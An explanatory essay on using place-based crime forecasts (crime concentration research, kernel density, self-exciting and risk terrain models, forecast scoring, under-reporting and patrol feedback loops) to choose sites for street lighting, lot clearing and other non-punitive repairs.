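# Using crime-location predictions to guide lighting, land repair and other supportive measures

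## Why crime concentrates in small places, and what a city can do about it

Crime in a city is concentrated on a small number of blocks, often the same ones year after year. Police departments have long used this pattern to decide where to patrol. Since about 2010, some have also used place-based prediction, software that estimates where crime is likely rather than who is likely to commit it. A city can also act on these estimates without involving the police, by giving them to the office that maintains street lights, the crews that clear vacant land, or agencies that offer services to people living nearby.

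In an invented but ordinary case, a forecast flags one street segment, meaning both sides of a street between two intersections. The segment has a bus stop at one end and a shop that sells beer until midnight at the other. Between them, two street lamps are out, and an overgrown lot sits next to an empty house with a broken back door. Police took about 60 crime reports there last year, mostly for evening robberies, fights outside the shop and thefts from parked cars. That makes the block a hot spot, a small place with far more crime than most others. The city can send a patrol, fix the lamps, clear the lot, or do several of these together. The right choice depends first on whether it makes sense to target a single block, and then on why the crimes happen there.

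### How much crime sits on how few streets

In *The Law of Crime Concentration and the Criminology of Place* (2015), the criminologist David Weisburd compared eight cities using the same unit, the street segment, and the same broad count of police crime reports. He measured the smallest share of segments that accounted for half of each city's reported crime. That share was 4.2 percent in Sacramento, 5.1 percent in Seattle, 5.5 percent in New York, 5.6 percent in Tel Aviv and 6.0 percent in Cincinnati. It was lower in three smaller cities, at 2.1 percent in both Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, and Redlands, California, and 3.5 percent in Ventura, California.

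Weisburd proposed a "law of crime concentration" on this basis: for a given measure of crime and a given small unit of geography, the percentage of places that accounts for a given share of crime falls within a narrow range. The pattern also held over time. Seattle recorded about 28,500 fewer incidents in 2004 than in 1989, but in every year between, half of the crime occurred on 4.6 to 5.8 percent of its street segments.

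Weisburd acknowledged that eight cities with convenient data are limited evidence for a law. *Crime concentrations at micro places*, a review by Weisburd, Zastrow and colleagues (2024), gathered 49 estimates from 47 papers. In the median estimate, 4.5 percent of streets accounted for half of the crime. The estimates ranged from 1.7 to 11.0 percent, which is wide for a law, but the middle half lay between 3.2 and 5.7 percent.

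Some of this concentration would appear even if crimes were scattered at random. New York had 295 murders in 2018 and has about 119,000 street segments. If every murder had happened on a different segment, with no clustering at all, a quarter of one percent of the segments would still hold all of them. In *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020) used simulation to account for this. They repeatedly scattered each city's crimes over its segments at random and recorded how small a share of segments held a quarter or half of the crimes by chance. Subtracting the real share from the random one gives the concentration that chance does not explain.

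If all crimes in New York were spread at random, a quarter of them would fall on 14.8 percent of street segments. In fact, a quarter fell on 1.2 percent, a gap of nearly 14 percentage points that shows clear concentration. For robbery, the random figure was about 3 percent and the actual figure about 1 percent. Chalfin and his coauthors read this gap of only two points as weak concentration. But the gap is small partly because it can never exceed the random figure, and robbery was still about three times as concentrated as it would be by chance.

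Two of their other findings matter more to a city assigning repair crews. Half of all crime occurred on 9.4 percent of segments in Chicago and 8.2 percent in Philadelphia, well above Weisburd's band. Within cities, crime was least concentrated in the neighborhoods with the most crime. In such a neighborhood, the flagged block may be only somewhat worse than the blocks around it, so fixing that block alone would leave most of the problem in place.

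Crime can differ sharply from one street to the next. In *Crime Hot Spots*, Weisburd and Zastrow (2021) mapped New York's crime reports for 2010, 2015 and 2020. Almost half of the street segments had no reports in a given year. The 1,154 segments with the most crime in 2010 had a median of 60 reports each, and they often adjoined streets with little or no crime. Nearly all the hot spots of 2010 were still hot spots in 2020. Chronic hot spots like these, where crime stays high for years, are better candidates for lasting repairs than temporary ones, where crime rises and then subsides. But a high count does not always mean a high risk to each visitor. The street with the most crime in New York ran beside Macy's department store, where many people pass and there is a lot to steal.

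### What a place contributes to a crime

In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson asked what has to come together for an offense to happen, whereas criminologists had mostly asked why certain people offend. Their answer, routine activity theory, is that someone willing to offend and a suitable target must be in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian present. The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?*, a guide from the professional body for police in England and Wales, counts security guards, police officers and locks as guardians. On the invented block, the evening bus brings suitable targets, tired people looking at their phones. The shop draws a crowd that may include somebody willing to rob them. The dead lamps and the empty house leave fewer neighbors able to see a robbery. Restoring one guardian would prevent some of the robberies, even if nobody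 became less willing to offend. The shopkeeper could be that guardian, and is also a place manager, the term for an owner, landlord, shopkeeper or agency with day-to-day control over a place.

This doesn't explain why the crimes fall on this block when the next one also has dark corners and parked cars. Crime pattern theory, developed by the Canadian criminologists Patricia and Paul Brantingham, offers an explanation based on how people move around. *Study the journey to crime*, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide for police analysts, explains that offenders, like everyone else, travel between a few nodes (home, work, places of recreation) along familiar paths, and find most of their opportunities on or near those routes. An analyst in England's West Midlands studied 258,074 trips to crimes and found that about half were shorter than a mile. Crimes also cluster at edges, where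 districts meet and strangers attract little notice. In Tallahassee, Florida, the Brantinghams found that burglaries were concentrated where rich areas bordered poor ones.

The bus stop and the shop are both nodes, and the walk between them is a path that runs past the lot. A parallel street with the same broken lamps may have little crime because few people have a reason to use it. The theory also helps rule out measures such as closing the block to through traffic, which would do little about robbers who arrive on foot.

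Situational crime prevention puts these ideas into practice. Ronald Clarke (1995), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, describes it as reducing the opportunities for specific kinds of crime by making them riskier, harder or less rewarding. Measures are matched to specific crimes because what stops a theft from a car may do nothing about a fight. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* groups the options under five aims, all of which have some use on the invented block. A new lock on the empty house increases the effort of getting in, working lamps increase the risk of being seen, and keeping little cash in the shop's till reduces the reward. Faster service at closing time removes one provocation to a fight. A posted rule against drinking on the pavement outside might serve the fifth aim, removing excuses.

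Crime prevention through environmental design (CPTED) uses similar measures but came from architecture. In *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), the writer Jane Jacobs argued that ordinary people keep a street safe, mostly without meaning to, when shops and windows face it and enough people use it throughout the day. The criminologist C. Ray Jeffery gave CPTED its name in 1971. In *Defensible Space* (1972), a study of housing projects, the architect Oscar Newman argued that residents look after the spaces they can see and regard as theirs, but not the lobbies and grounds that seem to belong to nobody. An overgrown lot is one of these neglected spaces. Cutting it back lets people in the houses opposite see it, and a low fence shows that somebody is in charge of it. CPTED and situational prevention overlap a good deal. The College of Policing associates CPTED with architecture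 and planning, and uses "situational" for any measure that makes offending harder or riskier.

The example block was invented to fit these theories, but many real streets with a bus stop, a late-night shop and a broken streetlight have almost no crime. Weisburd wrote in 2015 that only a handful of studies had examined why particular places become hot spots. The causes he and Zastrow list for New York include concentrated poverty and neighbors who do not trust one another enough to step in, as well as opportunity. The theories suggest possible causes for a flagged block, but someone has to visit it to find out which ones apply.

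### Whether the crime just moves

If the crimes on a block would have happened somewhere anyway, repairing the block should move them nearby. Criminologists call this displacement, the movement of crime from a treated place to other places, times or targets. In a diffusion of benefits, crime also falls on untreated streets near a treated place, perhaps because offenders cannot tell exactly where the changes stop.

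In *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of place-based measures and concluded that the measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. One review, covering 34 studies of police work on specific local problems, found no significant displacement and some signs that the benefits spread to nearby areas. Another, which looked at areas as large as neighborhoods and cities, found no significant displacement or spread of benefits, though none of its studies was a randomized trial.

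Crime pattern theory gives a reason to expect that crime will not simply move elsewhere when one place is made safer. A robber who can no longer use the dark walk between a bus stop and a shop needs another place with as steady a supply of targets, in an area the robber already knows, and there may not be one. However, much of the evidence on whether crime moves comes from police operations rather than measures such as lighting. Counting crimes on the surrounding streets would also miss robbers who switched to a different hour or a different crime.

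### From pin maps to prediction software

Police have always forecast crime in some way. Before prediction software, sergeants sent extra officers wherever they thought trouble was likely. Maps of past crimes made these guesses more systematic. In the 1990s, researchers and police departments developed hot spots policing, which focuses police time on small areas with high crime, using tactics that range from visible patrol to intensive enforcement.

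In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, funded seven police agencies to develop predictive models, according to a July 2026 history by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, at about the same time. Its developers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, reasoning that one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. Officers received maps marked with boxes 500 feet on a side and spent spare patrol time inside them. The average street segment in New York is 393 feet long, so a box of that size covers a block and parts of its neighbors. That is precise enough to direct a patrol car, but a repair crew would still have to find out which lamp needs fixing.

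The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the record of a workshop, describes another early tool, a model that searched for spots where several risky features overlap, such as gas stations open late at night, and then proposed changes to the physical environment. Risk terrain modeling (RTM) works this way, predicting crime from nearby features such as bars, bus stops and vacant buildings.

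Nancy La Vigne, then director of the National Institute of Justice, told the same workshop that the agency had funded early research on algorithms to find the causes of hot spots so that somebody could address them. In practice, she said, police used the predictions to direct patrols, which too often led to over-policing. Her remarks appear in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024).

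Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after its police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, banned predictive policing that year. The company renamed itself Geolitica, and its clients later moved to SoundThinking (formerly ShotSpotter), which now includes prediction in a wider set of police products. As of 2026, the R Street Institute judges that stand-alone predictive policing has largely receded and that forecasting has moved into broader software. A police department may therefore receive crime forecasts it never chose to buy, as part of a larger software package.

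Predicting who will be involved in crime has a worse history than predicting where crime will happen. From 2012, Chicago's police scored residents from 0 to 500 on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. An evaluation of the first version found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested and no less likely to be shot, and the city ended the program in 2019. Person-based prediction continues elsewhere. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed an investigation by the news site 404 Media into US Border Patrol units that analyze Americans' financial records and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers without suspecting them of a specific crime.

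A crime forecast for a block doesn't identify individuals, and unlike a list of names, it can lead to a repair. But the difference between predicting places and predicting people depends on how the forecast is used. An officer who treats everyone on the flagged block as a suspect is using it as a prediction about people.

### Support, punishment and the patrol car

A supportive response adds safety, repair or services to a place without stops, arrests, fines or evictions. A punitive response uses or threatens those measures. On the invented block, new lamps, a cleared lot and an outreach worker for the people who drink outside the shop are supportive, while stopping and searching those people is punitive.

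Whether a response is supportive or punitive depends on the method the city uses, even when the result is the same. If a city crew clears the lot, the response is supportive. If the city fines the owner every week until the owner clears it, the response is punitive. Calling a fine punitive does not mean it is unfair. An owner who has let a house rot beside a bus stop for ten years may well deserve one.

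Visible patrol falls between supportive and punitive measures. An officer who walks the block in the evening and talks to the shopkeeper may punish no one. In routine activity theory, such an officer is a capable guardian. Some residents will want this kind of patrol. A study of how residents keep order on hot spot streets, published by the Manhattan Institute, describes hot spots policing as an important first step, because such streets can be too dangerous for residents to intervene as they would like. But unlike a street lamp, an officer can also stop, search and arrest people. Whether a patrol stays supportive depends on its orders, its supervision and how each officer behaves.

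The city can combine enforcement with other measures in the places where crime concentrates, as Abt and his coauthors recommend. On the invented block, a patrol could begin tonight. The lamps might take a few weeks, and the empty house might take much longer if nobody can find its owner.

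## Choosing a forecast that suits a lasting change

As a rule, a forecast should look about as far ahead as the response will last. A patrol can follow a forecast for tonight because it can go to a different block tomorrow. An agency can move an outreach worker every few months, so the worker can follow a forecast for the season. A street lamp may stand for decades, so it belongs in a chronic hot spot, where crime is likely to stay high for years. The same applies to demolitions and redesigned bus stops.

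Many studies of crime forecasting cover forecasts only a day ahead, and the method that best predicts tomorrow's crime may not be the best for predicting the next ten years. Most forecasts a city is likely to come across use one of four methods: counts of past crimes, kernel density maps, self-exciting models and risk terrain modeling.

### Counts of past crimes

The simplest forecast is that crime will happen where it happened before. An analyst divides the city into street segments or small grid cells, counts one type of crime in each over a fixed period, and ranks them by total.

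The main choice is how long a period to count. Luck has a large effect on a ranking of blocks that covers only a short period. Suppose a thousand blocks each average three robberies a year. If the robberies happen independently, about 84 of those blocks will have six or more in a given year by chance, and an analyst who counted only that year would mistake them for the worst blocks. On average, fewer than one block would have six or more three years in a row. An analyst choosing sites for lamps should therefore count several years and look at each year separately.

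In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) used two forecasts that flagged very different places in Pittsburgh. They divided the city into cells 500 feet on a side and forecast serious violent crime one week ahead, every week for three years. One forecast was each cell's average over the previous 12 months. When it flagged the top 1 percent of cells, about 70 percent of its selections were cells it flagged every week. A lighting department needs that consistency, though it is a drawback for a police chief who wants to spread patrols around the city.

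The other forecast was for temporary hot spots. The researchers trained a neural network on recent crimes and emergency calls to predict how far crime in each cell would rise above that cell's 12-month average. Only 3.5 percent of the network's selections were cells it selected in more than a quarter of the weeks.

Chronic hot spots also had more serious violence than temporary ones. In the patrol trial that followed, among flagged cells in the comparison group, which received no extra patrols, the chronic hot spots averaged one serious violent crime every 12 weeks and the temporary ones averaged one every 62 weeks. A lamp at a temporary hot spot could therefore prevent little serious violence, even while the flare-up lasted.

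### Kernel density maps

A count by block ignores what happens just around the corner. Kernel density estimation spreads each past crime over the area around it, as a small hill of risk that is highest where the crime took place. The software adds up the hills and colors the map by their total height. With the usual bell-shaped hill, the density at a spot $x$ is

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2\pi\beta^2}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

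where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the locations of the past crimes and $\beta$, the bandwidth, sets how wide each hill is. One bandwidth away from a crime, its contribution has fallen to 61 percent of the peak. At two bandwidths it is 14 percent, and at three it is about 1 percent.

With a bandwidth of 300 feet, a cluster of robberies outside a shop will also raise the estimated risk on the quiet street behind it. A repair crew would have to check the individual crime reports to learn which street has the problem.

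Kernel density estimation is a standard method in police work, according to *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (Moews, 2025). Moews is concerned that very dense peaks, such as Chicago's downtown Loop, draw attention away from less crowded areas with similar problems. To find those areas too, Moews adjusted the distances between crimes according to how dense their surroundings were. Moews applied this method to Chicago's crime reports for 2001 to 2022 and also found that the mix of crimes inside hot spots changed over time, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. A block can therefore remain a hot spot while its main problem changes from theft to assault, and a repair chosen to reduce theft may do little about assault.

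### Self-exciting models

PredPol's forecasts relied on the temporary rise in risk that follows a burglary, which may happen because the burglar comes back to a street that is now familiar. Shootings can set off retaliation in a similar way. A self-exciting point process, the kind of model behind PredPol, separates this temporary rise from the risk that is always there:

$$r(x,t)=b(x)+\sum_{\text{earlier crimes }k} h(x-x_k,\;t-t_k)$$

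Here $r(x,t)$ is the expected rate of crime at place $x$ and time $t$. The background rate $b(x)$ varies by place but not over time. Each earlier crime $k$, at place $x_k$ and time $t_k$, adds a boost $h$ that shrinks with distance and time.

Suppose a street has a background rate of 0.2 burglaries a week. A burglary last night added a boost of 0.1, which halves every two weeks. The rate is now 0.3 a week, 50% above the background rate. In two weeks it will be 0.25, and in eight weeks about 0.206. A lamp installed two months from now will be too late to affect the boost, but it can lower the background rate for as long as it works. Reducing the boost requires a quick response, which need not be a patrol. Somebody could repair the broken door today and warn the neighbors to lock theirs.

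Lowering the background rate also prevents some of the crimes that would have followed. If each crime sets off 0.3 further crimes on average, and each of those sets off 0.3 more, every background crime accounts for 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + ..., or about 1.43 crimes, including itself. Preventing ten background crimes would therefore prevent about 14 in all, provided the lamp does not change how readily one crime leads to another.

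A map of tonight's risk combines the background rate and the boosts. A city choosing where to put lamps should ask for the background rate alone.

It is hard to tell from crime records how much of a place's risk is lasting and how much comes from earlier crimes. A street with three burglaries in a month may be permanently attractive to burglars, or the first burglary may have led to the other two. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2018), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, simulated crimes on a grid to test what happens when an analyst ignores repeat crimes. They placed a risky feature in a square and a harmless one in a ring around it. Crimes in the square set off others just outside it, so an ordinary regression made the harmless feature appear to raise crime too. Leaving out real features of the place causes the opposite error, making the boost from earlier crimes look larger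 than it is. Their model estimates both effects at once, but they warn that any important feature missing from the data can still distort the results.

### Risk terrain modeling

Risk terrain modeling (RTM) starts from the features of a place. Caplan, Kennedy and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Terrain Modeling for Spatial Risk Assessment*, explain the method using the 17,682 burglaries reported in Chicago in 2013. They divided the city into 36,480 cells, each 426 feet on a side, about the length of a Chicago block. They listed 24 features that might be related to burglary, including bars, schools, foreclosed homes and requests to the city to fix broken street lights.

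The researchers next tested how far the influence of each feature might reach. For every cell, they recorded whether it lay within about two, four, six or eight blocks of the feature. They also noted whether it was in an area where the feature was unusually common, measured over the same four distances. This gave eight yes-or-no variables for each of the 24 features, or 192 in all.

With so many variables, some will match the pattern of burglaries by luck. The software therefore fits a penalized Poisson regression, a model for counts that pushes weak effects toward zero. It then adds and removes the remaining variables one at a time, and keeps a variable only if the improvement in fit justifies the extra complexity. In Chicago, 15 of the 24 features survived. The final model has the form

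$$\log(\text{expected crimes in a cell})=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the feature affects the cell and 0 if it does not. Because the effects add up on a logarithmic scale, they multiply on the ordinary one. The relative risk value of a feature is $e^{\beta}$, the factor by which it multiplies the cell's expected crime.

Suppose an empty house has a relative risk value of 2.5 and a bus stop has a value of 1.4. A cell near both has 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5 times the baseline risk. If similar cells near neither average two robberies a year, the model predicts seven for this one.

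These are some of the values that Caplan and colleagues found for burglary in Chicago:

| Feature | How the model measured it | Relative risk value |
|---|---|---|
| Foreclosed property | within about 2 blocks | 3.99 |
| Report of an abandoned vehicle | within about 4 blocks | 2.00 |
| Problem buildings | high density, over about 2 blocks | 1.94 |
| Report of alley lights out | within about 2 blocks | 1.58 |
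| Bus stop | within about 4 blocks | 1.29 |
| Report of street lights out | within about 2 blocks | 1.17 |

A cell near both kinds of broken light has about 1.9 times the baseline rate of burglary (1.58 × 1.17). With a foreclosed property nearby as well, the rate is about 7.4 times the baseline. These values show which features tend to be found near burglaries, but a feature can predict crime without causing it.

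A cell's combined value is the ratio of its expected burglary rate to that of a cell with none of the risky features. Some cells had a value above 85.75, which means their expected rate was more than 85.75 times as high. The paper mistakenly describes these cells as having "an 85.75 percent or greater likelihood" of burglary.

### How to score a forecast

The hit rate is the share of later crimes that fall inside the flagged area. It is easy to raise by flagging more of the city, and a forecast that flagged every street would score 100 percent. The predictive accuracy index, which Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008) proposed in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, corrects for this:

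$$\text{PAI}=\frac{\text{share of crimes captured}}{\text{share of area flagged}}$$

If 24 percent of crimes fall in 3 percent of the area, the index is 24 / 3 = 8. The flagged places have eight times as much crime as expected in a randomly chosen area of the same size.

The index's maximum falls as more of the city is flagged, from about 33 at 3 percent of the area to 5 at 20 percent. *A Digital Shadow for Modeling, Studying and Preventing Urban Crime* (Palma-Borda, Guzmán and Belmonte, 2025) lists an earlier simulation of robberies in New York that scored 10.25 at 3 percent and 4.51 at 20 percent. The flagged places held about 31 percent of the robberies in the first case and 90 percent in the second, despite the lower score. Two forecasts are comparable only if they flag the same share of the city, and that share should match what the city can afford to treat.

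A lighting crew would need a much shorter list of places than the official hot spots in Dallas. *Recent Papers on Hot Spots of Crime in Dallas* (Wheeler, 2020) reports that there were 54 of them, averaging a little over a square mile each and covering about 20 percent of the city.

The test period also matters. Most published scores cover the week, month or year after the forecast. To choose sites for lamps, a city could instead make a forecast from its records from 2020 to 2022 and score it on crimes from 2023 to 2025.

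### Does a complex model beat a list?

*Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning* (Wheeler and Steenbeek, 2020) compared long-term forecasts of robbery in Dallas for 200-foot grid cells. Its own method, a random forest, averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts places by a series of questions, such as how far away the nearest liquor store is. The random forest was far more accurate than risk terrain modeling (RTM) or kernel density estimation, but only slightly more accurate than the count of past robberies.

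RTM did worse than the count of past crimes partly because its models are so simple. As Wheeler explains, RTM gives every subway entrance in a city the same risk value, although most are fairly safe and a few have a lot of crime. It also treats risk as constant up to a set distance and much lower beyond it, although real risk fades gradually. A model with two features can make only four different predictions, for places with neither feature, one, the other, or both. A count of past crimes reflects everything that makes a particular entrance dangerous, including causes that nobody has put in a database.

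In a supplementary test, Wheeler and Steenbeek gave a random forest only the map coordinates of each cell as inputs, and it still predicted future robberies very well. The locations of past crimes seem to provide much of the information needed for a forecast.

The results in Pittsburgh were similar. Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared ten methods, including kernel density estimation, two self-exciting models and several neural networks. The 12-month average captured more serious violence than any other method when 3 percent of the city or less was flagged. Most of the other methods were not far behind, but the simpler of the two self-exciting models did worst when only the top 1 percent of the city was flagged. The forecasts were for the following week, so a model that responds to recent crimes should have had an advantage.

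RTM looks better in Marchment and Gill's (2021) *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk terrain modelling*, which covered 25 studies and 12 types of crime. In the 16 studies with usable figures, the riskiest 10 percent of cells contained an average of 44.7 percent of later cases, ranging from 22.5 to 85.1 percent. The median accuracy index was 7.42, but values ranged from 1.71 for car theft to 41.04 for robbery. Because the results vary so much, the averages are a poor guide to what any one city should expect.

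The review's comparisons of RTM with kernel density maps had mixed results. RTM did better for thefts from vehicles in Fukuoka, Japan, and for child maltreatment in Fort Worth, Texas. Kernel density maps did better for robbery in Milan, although RTM's accuracy there was steadier over time, an advantage when planning a lasting repair. In Brooklyn, the average index for robbery was 3.61 for RTM and 3.11 for kernel density, a difference that could easily be chance. Places that both methods flagged scored 7.18, perhaps partly because they covered a smaller area, which tends to raise the index.

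Marchment and Gill conclude that RTM is an effective forecasting method, and their evidence shows that it predicts much better than chance. However, they mostly describe comparisons with kernel density maps and other statistical models, and the results from Dallas suggest that a plain count is harder to beat. They also warn that journals may be less likely to publish disappointing results. The review's funding came from the Newark Public Safety Collaborative, a partnership based at Rutgers University, where researchers developed RTM.

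### Newer models

Recent work has mostly aimed at shorter forecasts. In *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025) trained a neural network on crime reports, census figures and mobile phone location data to predict crime 12 hours ahead in Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. The model correctly predicted more than 65 percent of the cases in which a grid cell had a crime, but over 90 percent of its predictions of crime were false. Crime is very rare at this scale, and in Baltimore about 98 percent of cells had no crime in a given 12-hour period.

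The network beat logistic regression, a random forest and a simpler neural network. The researchers did not compare it with a ranking by past counts, and they left out self-exciting models because they thought a fair comparison would need a more elaborate network. They suggest adjusting the lighting in high-risk areas as one possible use. That could work for lamps that a city can brighten remotely for a night, but a 12-hour forecast has little value for deciding where to put a new lamp.

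Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive models were more accurate than conventional hot spot methods and, on average, less biased. But the predictive models' bias grew faster, so they might become the more biased option in a longer run. A test over a few months is therefore weak evidence about a system that a city will use for years.

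Palma-Borda and colleagues built a simulation of daily life in Málaga, Spain, in which artificial residents move around the city and sometimes commit crimes. They calibrated it with more than 300,000 crime reports from 2010 to 2018. Planners could use such a simulation to test a change to a street before paying for it. The result would depend heavily on the rules the programmers gave the simulated offenders. If those rules make offenders avoid light, new lamps will reduce crime in the simulation even if they would not in Málaga.

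### When a model is worth having

For a city that wants a list of places for lasting repairs, several years of crime counts are a good start, and a spreadsheet can produce them. A more complex model is worth using only if it provides something the counts don't.

A new housing estate or bus station has no past crimes to count, but RTM can estimate its risk from what surrounds it. Wheeler and Steenbeek likewise suggest using their model for "what-if" questions, such as what to expect if a bar opens on a certain corner. The estimate depends on the new bar being like existing bars in similar places, and it could be badly wrong if earlier bars opened on streets that were already dangerous.

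Rare crimes are also hard to forecast. Most blocks have no murders in a given year, and a single murder is little help in predicting the next year. Counting over a longer period helps, as does including related crimes such as non-fatal shootings. A model can also use patterns shared by many similar places, but this doesn't always work better than looking at past crimes. For homicide in Bogotá, a study in Marchment and Gill's review found an accuracy index of 3.53 for risk terrain modelling (RTM) and 6.43 for hot spots based on earlier killings.

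A model can also suggest why a block has so much crime, which a list of counts does not. *A Fuzzy Logic Framework for Community-Aware Crime Hotspot Detection* (2026) points out that finding a dangerous place does not by itself prevent any crime. RTM provides a short list of features to check, and the random forest in Dallas can do something similar for a single cell. In Wheeler and Steenbeek's example, the model predicts five crimes at a place and attributes 3.6 to the distance to the nearest liquor store, 1.3 to poverty and 0.1 to everything else. An inspector might visit the liquor store first, but the robberies may have happened there even without the store.

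## Checking the crime data, and what errors cost when the response is help

All of these forecasts depend on police records, which leave out many crimes. A street can look safe on a crime map because little crime happens there or because people don't report it.

### What police records contain and miss

A crime enters police data when someone reports it or an officer comes across it, and the police then record it as a crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), about 80 percent of crime reports come from victims or witnesses, about 6 percent from police on the scene, and the rest from alarm systems, other officials and offenders. Drug offenses are different because people who buy drugs rarely call the police about it, so drug records depend heavily on where officers looked.

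Many crimes never get as far as the first step. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of Americans what crimes they have experienced and whether the police heard about them. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, give these shares:

| Crime | Share reported to police, 2023 | Share reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
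| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 43% | 41% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |

The figures for robbery and rape changed a lot in one year. The 2024 figures come from half the usual sample because the other half received a new questionnaire, so a city should be wary of treating either year's figure as the true rate.

Some victims don't report crimes because they fear reprisal, think the crime too trivial, or expect the police to do nothing. Research that Moews reviews found that residents are more willing to report when they see the police as just and legitimate, and that this matters more than whether they think the police are effective.

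The evidence is mixed on whether victims in poor or Black neighborhoods always report crime least often, so a city has to find out where its own reporting gaps are. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites an American study in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults where the victim and offender were both Black, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairings. It also cites research linking neighborhood disadvantage to lower reporting of simple assaults, but not of robberies or aggravated assaults.

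### How patrols can distort the map

Suppose Elm Street and Oak Street have the same amount of drug dealing, and officers record one offense for every five visits to either street. The department makes 100 visits a year. Out of habit, it starts with 60 on Elm and 40 on Oak, and each year it moves ten visits to whichever street had more recorded offenses.

| Year | Visits to Elm | Visits to Oak | Offenses recorded on Elm | Offenses recorded on Oak |
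|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 16 | 4 |

By the third year, Elm appears to have four times as much crime as Oak. This can happen even if every officer is honest and treats both streets alike. If the department instead divided its visits in proportion to the records, the split would stay at about 60 to 40, and the error would persist without growing.

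Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled this process as an urn holding balls of two colors, one color for each area. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and the officer goes to the area of that color. The ball goes back, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color is added. When the two areas have equal crime, the mix settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls, so it doesn't reliably reach an even split. When an officer finds crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, the officer ends up going to the second area every time, although a split in proportion to crime would be about 48 to 52.

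Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop because they come in regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in two parts of Oakland, California, where the area with more drug use should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. When the model used only officers' own discoveries as data, it sent all patrols there. If residents' reports count as much as officers' discoveries and reflect the true crime rates, the paper's formula gives about 60 percent, so the loop still distorts the result slightly.

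In the best-known test, *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared Oakland's police drug records with estimates of where drug users lived. They made these estimates by combining a national health survey with an artificial population that matched the census. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. When the researchers added 20 percent more recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent patrols, its forecasts became increasingly concentrated on those places.

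PredPol's makers objected that they did not forecast drug crime or use arrest data, and critics pointed out that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors and that citizens' reports are uneven too. Both replies are reasonable. The Oakland figures are a good reason to keep drug offenses out of the data, but a city still can't use them to measure how distorted its burglary map is.

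The loop also depends on patrols finding crimes rather than preventing them. Akpinar and colleagues note that officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols during the Pittsburgh trial of chronic and temporary hot spots. Patrols like these add few arrests to the data, and if they deter crime, they may make the patrolled streets look safer than they would be without the patrols.

The problem is not limited to software. The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, describes a Los Angeles study in which PredPol's founders found similar arrest rates for people of color whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. The software may have been no worse than the analysts, but both could have been biased. In the Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues, conventional hot spots policing also developed feedback loops. When the researchers used all recorded crime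 from 2018 and 2019, PredPol and kernel density maps both drifted toward sending more officers to White neighborhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding a larger share of officers' discoveries from places that officers visit more. Suppose 90 visits to Elm produce 18 recorded offenses and 10 visits to Oak produce 2. Keeping 10 percent of Elm's records and 90 percent of Oak's leaves an average of 1.8 for each street, which correctly shows them as equal. The analyst must know which records came from patrols, and the method assumes that officers' discoveries and residents' reports both follow the true crime rates. The researchers warn that it may fail where that assumption is wrong.

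### Whether lamps and repairs feed the same loop

If inflated crime records lead the city to put a street lamp on Elm Street, the lamp will not add to those records the way extra patrols would, by stopping people and filing reports. Neither will clearing a vacant lot. But the original error remains, and Oak Street may wait years for a lamp it needs just as much.

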